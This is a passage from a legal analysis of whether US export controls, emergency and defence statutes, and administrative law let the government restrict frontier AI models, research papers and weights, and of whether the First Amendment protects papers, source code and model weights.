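Three days after the letter, before its text was public, University of Minnesota law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he thought the analysis depended entirely on what exactly Commerce was controlling.

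Weights fit the regulations best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive Fable's weights, so a control on the weights would instead affect employees who work directly with them and are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and make it hard for American companies to hire foreign talent.

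Commerce could instead treat dangerous answers as technology. If a foreign user got instructions from Fable for building a tool to break into computers, those instructions might be information necessary for developing a controlled item. This avoids the difficulty about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. The control list already covers some technology for developing intrusion software, with an exception for reporting vulnerabilities so they can be fixed. Detailed attack instructions could be controlled, while help finding and fixing bugs in the user's own program probably would not be.

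However, this theory covers only particular answers, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein therefore thought Commerce could justify cutting off all foreign access only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. *Harvard Law Review* replies that Lutnick's letter, once public, turned out to restrict the models by name and did not mention answers or any controlled item those answers might help build. It adds that answers nobody has received yet are only potential access, which BIS had said is not a release. A narrower letter about specified kinds of answers would have been easier to defend. Anthropic could have complied by improving its filters, which is roughly how the dispute ended.

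### Legion's lawsuit and the exception for information

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the directive, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its legal software on Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

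The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President regulate or block many dealings with foreign countries and nationals after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury Department uses it to impose sanctions. In 1988 Congress added the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress made clear in 1994 that this protection applies regardless of format. The protection does not cover some material, including information whose disclosure would violate the espionage laws.

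The Treasury has read the exception as covering only works that are already complete. In 2003 it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes many journals, that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. Publishers sued the following year, and the Treasury then issued a general licence for ordinary editing and publishing. On the Treasury's reading, the exception would protect the training paper once it was finished, but might not protect an answer that Fable writes for a foreign user, because the answer doesn't exist until the user asks for it.

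Courts have sometimes read the exception more broadly. In 2020 two federal district judges blocked parts of the first Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on the video app TikTok because they would have cut off videos and messages that users exchanged with people abroad. A developer could similarly argue that cutting off an AI service indirectly restricts the text it delivers. Legion made a related argument that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

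Legion's difficulty was that Lutnick had relied on the export statute, which has no equivalent exception. The exception would matter much more if a president used emergency powers to impose the same restriction. The government would also probably have invoked the export statute's limits on court review before defending the letter.

No court ruled on these questions. Legion dropped the case after access returned, its lawyers' firm confirmed at the end of July (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Because Commerce withdrew the letter after 18 days, the government never had to show a judge that using a model is an export, and no ruling prevents Commerce from trying again.

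### The Justice Department's doubts in 1978

Long before, the government's own lawyers had concluded that export rules could amount to unlawful censorship. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE that presenting papers on cryptography at a forthcoming conference might violate the State Department's arms-export rules, which covered technical information about cryptographic equipment. The rules exempted published information, but a footnote made authors responsible for getting government approval before they published. Together, these provisions freed authors from export control only after an official had approved publication.

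President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department about the export rules. John Harmon, head of its Office of Legal Counsel, replied on 11 May 1978 that they were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists and mathematicians. He objected that the standards for refusing a licence were too vague and that authors had no prompt way to challenge a refusal in court. But he accepted that the government had a serious interest in cryptography, and thought a narrower system of review with proper safeguards might be lawful.

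The opinion was advice within the executive branch and does not bind courts, which took up the question in the Bernstein and Junger cases of the 1990s. It also changed little at first. Many cryptographers learned of it only through congressional hearings in 1980, and the State Department kept the footnote until 1984. Harmon's reasoning applies closely to the encryption proof, a mathematical idea from private researchers, but less directly to Lutnick's letter, which restricted a commercial service and left Anthropic free to publish papers about it.

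### A Dutch manuscript and a Chinese list

A Dutch court has ruled on whether a scientist needs an export licence to send an unpublished paper to a journal, a question no American court has decided. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. He wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*. An American advisory board first recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiment, but in March 2012 it supported publishing a revised manuscript in full.

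The Dutch government considered sending the manuscript to the United States an export of technology under European Union rules, which control H5N1 and other dangerous viruses. Fouchier thought he did not need a licence but applied for one under protest in April 2012. He received it within days, and *Science* published the paper in June.

The medical centre went to court anyway, because it wanted to establish that scientists do not need permission to publish. The European rules exempt information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research". In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied, because the manuscript contained new methods that were not yet public and the work had a practical aim, in that it could help the world prepare for a pandemic. In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set this ruling aside on procedural grounds. The medical centre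 had received the licence it applied for, so the judges did not decide whether it had needed one.

The Haarlem ruling therefore has no legal force, but it shows how much depends on the wording of an exemption. European law exempted research without a specific practical aim, while the American exclusion for fundamental research also covers applied work intended for publication. The training paper has an obvious practical aim, to make training cheaper. If its method had been on the control list, publishing it would have required a licence under the Haarlem court's reasoning but not under current American regulations.

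China's proposal is closer in subject to Lutnick's letter but differs in what it covers. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, the only ways Anthropic's customers had used Fable.

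The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Like the American exclusion, the exemption does not cover unpublished results. The simplified licensing suggests that a Chinese company may still need permission for the first open release of a listed technology. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The draft is not final, but ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

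## Whether the executive can act without a new statute

None of the existing powers over government files, nuclear data, patents or exports lets an official declare the training paper secret. To create a general scheme for classifying research without asking Congress, a president would have to claim a constitutional power or rely on a statute written for another purpose. Mark and Scher think neither would work.

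### The argument that only Congress can do it

The argument that the executive needs a new statute has four premises. An order that forbids private people to publish their own work makes law. Making law is Congress's job, so the President needs either a statute or a power that comes directly from the Constitution. The Constitution gives the President no such power over research by people outside the government. No existing statute grants that power clearly enough.

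The first three premises rest mainly on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his powers as commander in chief and head of the executive branch. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Black wrote for the majority that Truman had made policy for private industry, which only Congress may do, and that command of the armed forces does not include the power to seize private property to keep factories running at home.

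Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's concurrence in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer than on the majority opinion. Jackson thought the President's power was strongest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the President acted against Congress's expressed or implied wishes.

A president who tried to classify the encryption proof would argue that Congress has been silent about AI and that presidents have long been in charge of national secrets. The researchers would answer that Congress has repeatedly decided when private work can be secret. It did so for nuclear data in 1946, inventions in 1951 and the protection of nuclear plants in 1980, each time limiting the law to a particular subject. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize factories in 1947. Laws on related subjects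 are weaker evidence of what Congress wants than a vote against the disputed power itself, so a court might put the encryption proof in Jackson's uncertain middle category. Even in that category, the President needs some constitutional basis, and *Egan* offers little support because it concerned access to the government's own secrets.

The fourth premise depends on how clear a statute has to be. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar. Mark and Scher recount that the Supreme Court saw this as restructuring the energy market and required "clear congressional authorization", which the agency could not show. Under this rule, called the major questions doctrine, an agency cannot use a vague or general phrase to claim a power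 of vast economic or political significance.

Mark and Scher have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to AI licensing, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and they apply it to research classification as well. Their argument is convincing for a scheme as broad as theirs, but less so for an order limited to attacks on encryption standards in current use, which would affect few researchers. Such an order might fall outside the doctrine, but some statute would still have to authorize it.

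Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice in 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. The Commerce Department's theory that using a model is an export would be weak on consistency, because its advisory opinions had supported the opposite view since 2009.

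Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an official discretion, and a judge then checks only that the official stayed within it. Government lawyers would therefore look for statutes that let the President do whatever the President considers necessary for national defence.

### The reply from national security

The best reply is that these rules were made for domestic regulation. Judges have long deferred to presidents on national security, and legislators know this when they write defence statutes in general terms. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about telephone and internet subsidies, Justice Kavanaugh wrote a concurrence that no other justice joined. He said the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, because Congress usually means to give the President substantial flexibility there. On this view,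 Congress's failure to mention AI in a statute of 1950 or 1977 should not count against the President. Congress cannot foresee every threat, and somebody might publish the attack before it could pass a new law.

Kavanaugh's point is about how to read statutes, so it helps a president only when there is a statute to interpret. Cases in which the Court required clear authority even in foreign affairs also weigh against it. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the State Department had refused passports to suspected Communists under a broadly worded law. Because the refusals restricted citizens' freedom to travel, the Court required clear authorization from Congress, and it ruled five to four that there was none. A judge would presumably require authorization at least as clear for restricting a mathematician's freedom to publish.

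### The emergency tariffs

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the President's power to "regulate" importation under IEEPA does not include the power to tax it. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under IEEPA, the emergency powers statute that Legion LegalTech later cited against the Anthropic directive. The government had argued that regulating imports included taxing them.

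The six justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, such as investigating, blocking and prohibiting transactions, and that raising revenue is not among them. They disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied it, noting that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. He concluded that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and that it applied despite the tariffs' effect on foreign affairs. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented and held to his view that the doctrine does not belong in foreign affairs.

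The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply divided over the major questions doctrine. Three justices have rejected an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs, three support one, and three did not need to decide. A president could still ask for an exception in a case about AI secrets.

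Such a president would have one advantage that Trump lacked. The Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone, and the government conceded that the President has no inherent authority to impose tariffs in peacetime, but it would not concede the same about national secrets. Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law* quotes Roberts's remark that the justices claim "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs," which suggests that they would listen to officials about the danger of a particular attack on encryption. But Roberts still ruled against the President, because the question was what Congress had authorized, not whether tariffs were wise.

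In other respects the decision hurts the case for acting without Congress. Roberts treated the lack of precedent as a warning sign, and no president is known to have used a general emergency or defence statute in peacetime to declare a private scientist's paper secret. Kagan's approach would be just as much of a problem for the government, because a judge who reads words in their ordinary sense is unlikely to find a power to censor in a list of powers over trade or production.

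The decision did not affect IEEPA's power to "prevent or prohibit" exports and other dealings in property in which a foreigner has "any interest". A government lawyer could argue that the foreign doctoral student, as a co-author, has an interest in the training paper. The researchers would rely on the exception for informational materials, which should protect a finished paper.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

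Officials have already used another statute to get information about AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct industry to meet national defence needs. President Biden cited it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. As Mark and Scher note, nobody challenged that order in court before President Trump revoked it, so no judge ruled on whether the Act authorised it.

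The Act's best-known power is the priority order, which lets the President require a company to accept a government contract and perform it ahead of other work. Such an order could make the company in the open-weights case run its model for the Defense Department before serving other customers, but the company could still release the weights. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in early 2026, it likewise wanted more from the company's models and was not trying to stop the company from publishing.

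The same section lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which is the most plausible basis for a restriction. Mark and Scher accept that, on a generous reading, the President could make cloud companies favour customers the government has vetted, or refuse all others. This would hinder someone who needed to rent computers to train a dangerous model, but it would not hinder the publication of a method.

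A president might try to go further and control who may have the weights or the paper. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The President must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in that market. Advanced chips might qualify. The Act's definition of materials also includes technical information that goes with their use, so the government could try to include a training method. But weights and papers are easy to copy, so the government would have to argue that the training paper is scarce because it is still unpublished.

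The provision on hoarding is also a poor basis for restricting publication. It makes it a crime to accumulate a designated scarce material beyond reasonable needs, and someone who posts a paper online is giving information away.

The information-gathering provision is much more useful to the government. It lets the President obtain information from anyone, as needed to administer or enforce the Act. The request must serve one of the Act's purposes, but the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a request for the encryption proof might well qualify. The NSA reportedly wants to see significant code-breaking findings first, and it could use this provision to request them if the President delegated the power to it. A company that refused would face a fine of up to $10,000, which is too small to matter to an AI company, but the statute also allows up to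 a year in prison.

In most cases, officials must keep the information they collect confidential, but the company remains free to publish the proof after handing over a copy. The Act also gives the President a general power to issue rules and orders, but only to carry out its other provisions. The government could therefore use the Act to force a company to disclose research to it, but nothing in the Act clearly lets the President forbid publication. Mark and Scher reach much the same conclusion from the Act's purpose, which is to increase supply. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the Trump administration turned to the Act for that purpose in October 2026, to raise the output of petrol and diesel.

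Even these powers are temporary. Most were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding law, printed by GovInfo in the Congressional Record, moved the date to 11 December 2026. The law took effect when the President signed it on 2 September, according to Smith (2026) in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, but it let the powers lapse for some weeks in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few provisions never expire, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list priority orders or information gathering among them.

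A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the powers to 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it in April by 41 votes to none. The bill would allow priority orders only during a declared emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and it would raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000. These changes would make it harder for a president to direct an AI company's work and easier to make the company answer questions.

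### The procedure an agency would face

Even if a court found a statute clear enough, the agency in charge would still have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. To make a rule that binds the public, an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers the important ones and issues a final version with its reasons. Under a 1993 executive order, the White House reviews a significant rule before the agency proposes it and again before the agency issues the final version.

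Mark and Scher's figures add up to 210 to 240 days if both White House reviews take the full 90 days and the comment period lasts 30 to 60 days. This total excludes the weeks spent drafting the rule and answering comments. A complex rule may need 180 days of comment, which would bring the total to 360 days.

If Commerce had sent a proposed rule to the White House on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, this process would have ended between early January and early February 2027. Developers release new models faster than that. Anthropic released three successive versions of Claude Opus, then its largest model, in a little over six months between May and November 2025. A rule that defined dangerous research by the abilities of the first version would have been two versions out of date when it appeared.

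If the agency wants developers to answer standard questions, it needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, apparently because their total omits the final 60-day review. The agency could complete some of these steps while writing its rule. The Act applies only to questions put to ten or more people or companies, and few companies train frontier models. However, the White House's rules presume that questions sent to most of an industry reach ten, so an agency could not rely on this exemption.

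An agency can shorten the process in several ways. The easiest is to skip White House review, which was created by executive order, so the president can exempt a rule from it. Mark and Scher want Congress to provide the exemption. A statutory exemption would be more durable but is not strictly necessary.

Public comment is harder to avoid because the Administrative Procedure Act requires it. The Act exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and Mark and Scher think AI rules could qualify, but courts have read the exemption more narrowly than its wording suggests. In *Independent Guard Association v. O'Leary* (1995), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to an Energy Department rule about a contractor's civilian guards at the nuclear test site in Nevada. If guarding nuclear weapons facilities is not automatically a military function, writing a machine-learning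 paper at a university is unlikely to be one. A rule on research inside a defence laboratory would be much more likely to qualify.

The other exception is for "good cause", when public comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Mark and Scher give the example of a 2003 rule for revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk. Aviation officials made the rule without prior public comment more than a year after the September 11 attacks, and a federal appeals court upheld their use of the exception. But judges say they apply the exception narrowly, and in 2022 a district judge struck down the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because health officials had misused it.

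For research classification, the best argument for good cause is that proposing a rule publicly would defeat its purpose. If an agency announced that it would forbid publication of a certain kind of attack on encryption in seven months, anyone who had such an attack and wanted to publish it would do so at once. The argument is weaker for efficient training methods, which laboratories discover continually and often keep to themselves. The agency could still issue an interim rule, effective immediately, and take comments afterwards.

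A court can also strike down a quickly made rule as arbitrary. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to examine the relevant evidence and explain its choice. If it classified only research on models trained above a certain amount of computing power, a judge would probably ask why it had ignored more efficient methods like the one in the training paper.

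### Why export controls are easier to use

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export control work under the Act from the general requirements for public comment, and from the chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act under which people normally sue agencies. Commerce can therefore add an item to its control list without warning. The main exception is the process for identifying emerging technologies, for which Congress required notice and comment. A company also gets a hearing before Commerce imposes a civil penalty.

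Companies can still challenge a control in court by arguing that it violates the Constitution, and criminal defendants can argue that the law does not cover what they did. A company can also claim that Commerce acted wholly outside its powers, but such claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company sued after Commerce restricted American exports to it over alleged forced labour. A federal appeals court held that the company could not use the ordinary grounds for review and had not shown that Commerce violated a clear command of the statute. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that claims of this kind are very narrow.

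This nearly reverses the major questions doctrine. In an ordinary lawsuit over a major power, the agency has to show that Congress clearly authorized what it did, but a company challenging an export control may have to show that Congress clearly forbade it. If the statute is unclear about AI models, the agency loses an ordinary lawsuit but probably wins one over an export control. Officials therefore have a strong reason to describe a restriction on AI as an export control, even when their worry has little to do with trade.

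### What a statute would have to say

After Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, Frazier (2026) wrote *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that people must be able to know the rules before the government enforces them and that officials must act only with clear authority, and he called on Congress to pass a framework for AI. He also quoted a statement in which Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but "as part of a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear".

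Most importantly, a statute for classifying research would have to expressly cover information that private people produce without government money or government secrets. It would also have to name the subjects covered, the official who decides, and what people may not do with the information once it is secret. Mark and Scher think Congress need not list every measure, as long as it is clear that the agency's power extends to both the publication of research and the release of weights. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this requirement is much easier to meet, and the Court applied it generously in *Consumers' Research*.

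A narrow new statute might let the Secretary of Commerce order any person to withhold, for up to 180 days, an unpublished method of defeating an encryption standard in current use. It would clearly cover the encryption proof but not the training paper, and courts would not have to look for the authority in an older statute.

If Congress exempted the agency from public comment, it could require a faster review, such as giving a panel of outside researchers with security clearances two weeks to object to a proposed definition. Congress would also have to decide whether and how soon people can challenge an order in court, because a licensing system for speech needs safeguards that the export statute lacks.

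Several bills would do part of this. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to the licensing half of Mark and Scher's proposal. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join an Energy Department testing programme and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would let officials see a company's research and hold back its model, but the company could still publish the research. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would settle only the question of remote access. Congress could also use the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI reports that drafts for fiscal 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons, the purchase of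 AI and adversaries' AI capabilities.

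## Whether papers, code and model weights are protected speech

A clear statute would settle who may classify AI research, but judges could still strike it down under the First Amendment. They would first decide whether the amendment covers what the government wants to keep secret. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason for the law, and almost any reason connected with security will do. If it does, they decide how strong the government's justification must be. A covered speaker can still lose. The amendment covers a campaign speech played from a van at midnight, for example, but a town can still make the driver turn the volume down.

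The First Amendment may not protect papers, source code and weights equally. Mark and Scher think it probably protects research papers and the algorithms used to train a model, but not the weights that training produces.

### Content-based and content-neutral laws

A content-based law singles out speech for its subject or message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such a law, so the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. A content-neutral law regulates speech for some other reason, such as noise, and courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs only an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In an example from Mark and Scher, a state ban on images of cannabis in public service announcements is content-based, while a ban on all televised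 announcements after 10 p.m. is content-neutral.

Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, but not always. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign donations, and explained that a law need not fit its purpose perfectly. Mark and Scher find this encouraging for AI rules that precisely define the dangers they address. They suggest that lawmakers borrow the risk categories that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their safety policies.

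### Scientific papers

The First Amendment covers a scientific paper as fully as it covers a newspaper. When the Supreme Court defined obscenity in 1973, it exempted works of serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Robert Bork, then a law professor, argued in 1971 that the amendment should protect only political speech and leave science to legislators, but the courts never adopted his view. In Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, the State Department refused permission for his academic paper as well as his code, and the district court held that the restriction on the paper was unconstitutional (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

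A rule for classifying papers would nearly always be content-based, because an official has to read a paper and judge what readers could learn from it before forbidding it. The government would therefore face strict scrutiny, and an even heavier burden if it acted before publication.

Detailed instructions can lose protection when the author means to help a criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Researchers who write for other researchers do not intend to help criminals, even if they realize that one might read the paper.

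Mark and Scher suggest that courts may give research from companies less protection than research from universities. This seems doubtful for most papers. Commercial speech, the less protected category, consists mainly of advertising, and whether a text belongs to it depends more on the content than on who paid the author. Newspapers don't fall into it merely because they make money. A paper in which Anthropic's researchers explain a training method offers nothing for sale. A company's statement that its new model costs half as much to run as a competitor's is much closer to an advertisement.

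### Source code in Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Source code is a harder case because people read it and computers run it. Three federal appeals courts considered this question between 1999 and 2001, and programmers have since summed up their rulings as "code is speech". In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an appeals court opinion about printable guns, Krause (2026) reviewed the three decisions and found that they support a narrower claim than the slogan.

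In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. It relied on evidence about cryptography and did not hold that all source code is expressive. One judge in the majority added that the code also controls computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that respect. The dissenting judge called encryption code a building tool.

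The majority expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version, because no one had presented evidence that people use it to express anything. Mark and Scher overstate this when they say the court declined to protect object code. That September the full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein's victory on appeal therefore binds no court, although judges still quote the reasoning.

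The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They considered the code's function only afterwards, when they chose intermediate scrutiny as the test for the export rules. They then sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules passed.

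The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), concerned a program for decrypting DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted both its source code and its object code. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reasoned that programmers are speaking in the constitutional sense when they send code to other programmers, but not when they send commands to a computer. The judges presumed that this applied to object code as well. Corley still lost, because they applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not the information it conveyed to readers.

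In *Vartuli* (2000), the same court had refused protection to currency-trading software whose sellers told customers to follow its buy and sell signals without thinking. Krause notes that a customer's click or keystroke does not turn such a program into speech, because the customer's mind is not really involved.

These rulings strongly support the view that the First Amendment can cover source code. They give little support for predicting that a programmer will win, because none of them gave anyone a lasting right to publish a program over the government's objection.

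### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns and gun parts on a 3D printer, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. The federal government first used its arms-export rules against the company. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted two to one not to suspend those rules while the case continued, without deciding whether the files were speech. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send someone digital instructions that may program a printer to make a gun, if the recipient is in the state and lacks a manufacturer's licence.

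Defense Distributed argued that the First Amendment protects all computer code. On 12 February 2026 a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New Jersey, rejected this. Judge Krause wrote for the panel that the amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. She thought the comparison with music in *Junger* failed, since writing a score does not enable it to carry out a task. If all code counted as speech, a law against distributing ransomware would be suspect.

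Judges in the Third Circuit must now consider a piece of code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what it is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The company's complaint had not made clear which files could program a printer, and the company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add the missing facts. The panel therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the First Amendment covers gun files.

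Six days before the ruling, the San Francisco City Attorney (2026) announced a lawsuit, brought jointly with California's attorney general, against Gatalog, a group that distributes code for printing guns. On 27 February, in a separate case against the same two officials, a federal judge in Florida called the Third Circuit's approach persuasive and refused temporary protection for lack of facts. The plaintiffs tried again in May with CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which asks the court to protect people who receive, view and archive such files as well as those who publish them.

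Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review its case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Sixth and Third Circuits now disagree about when a program's function matters. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and the code's function affects only how closely judges examine the law. Under Krause's test, the code's function can keep it outside the First Amendment altogether. The courts do disagree, but this case may not clearly raise the issue, because *Junger* concerned source code and Krause doubted that design files fit either category of code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and there was no decision on the petition at the start of December, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

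Commentators have read the Third Circuit's ruling in opposite ways. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, while a law journal's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) called the court's test a new obstacle. The obstacle is small for AI researchers, who can easily explain what their code does, who reads it and why they published it. A company that wants to release model weights would have more trouble.

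### The argument over model weights

The case against protecting weights, as Rozenshtein and Mark and Scher make it, has four steps:

1. The First Amendment covers code only when people use it to communicate with one another.
2. People do not read weights or discuss them number by number.
3. Weights work as instructions that make a computer turn an input into an output.
4. Someone who distributes weights is therefore distributing a tool.

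Rozenshtein compares a few lines of Python that define a toy model with that model's weights, which are a list of numbers. Anyone who knows a little programming can follow the Python, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing them by computer. He grants that weights resemble scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph, and that they are in a sense a compressed version of the training text. But he thinks this matters little, because people mainly use weights to run a model, not to learn about the world.

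The second step is weaker than it seems. Nobody reads the numbers in a digital film either, yet the First Amendment covers the film. Researchers also study weights directly, in a field called interpretability, to find out how a model represents facts and reaches its answers, which they cannot do through a chat window. Rozenshtein answers this kind of argument with a point from the law professor Orin Kerr, who noted that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand somebody the lock. People can learn from any object, and if that were enough, the First Amendment would cover everything. This is a good reply to the claim that weights are speech because researchers study them, but it does not address the comparison with film.

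Comparing model weights to object code does not settle whether weights are protected speech. Rozenshtein writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but the judges in *Corley* presumed that it is protected when one programmer sends it to another. They reasoned that a skilled programmer can understand object code, which is much harder to say of weights.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, takes the other side. In June 2026, when Commerce had cut off Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, EFF argued that software conveys ideas and know-how, and that people need access to such tools in order to express themselves. It accepted that the risks might justify limited regulation. EFF was writing about access to models in general, but its position can be extended to weights:

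1. Weights hold information that the model learned from its training data.
2. People get at this information by running the model, as they watch a film by playing a file.
3. The First Amendment protects a person's right to receive information, whoever or whatever it comes from.
4. A ban on distributing weights takes away one way of receiving it.

The right to receive information has solid support. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign Communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Although the foreign governments that sent the mail had no First Amendment rights, the Americans who wanted to read it did. Rozenshtein accepts a version of the argument. He thinks the government could not ban a video game on the ground that its object code is unreadable, and that users of AI models may have similar rights.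 But he adds that most people use models over the internet and do not need the weights.

That is true of most people, but not of someone who wants to inspect a model, retrain it, or ask it questions that no company can record. It also holds only if some company offers the same model remotely. The strongest claim to protection for weights therefore belongs to the people who would use them, and it depends on whether a model's answers are speech.

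### What a model writes

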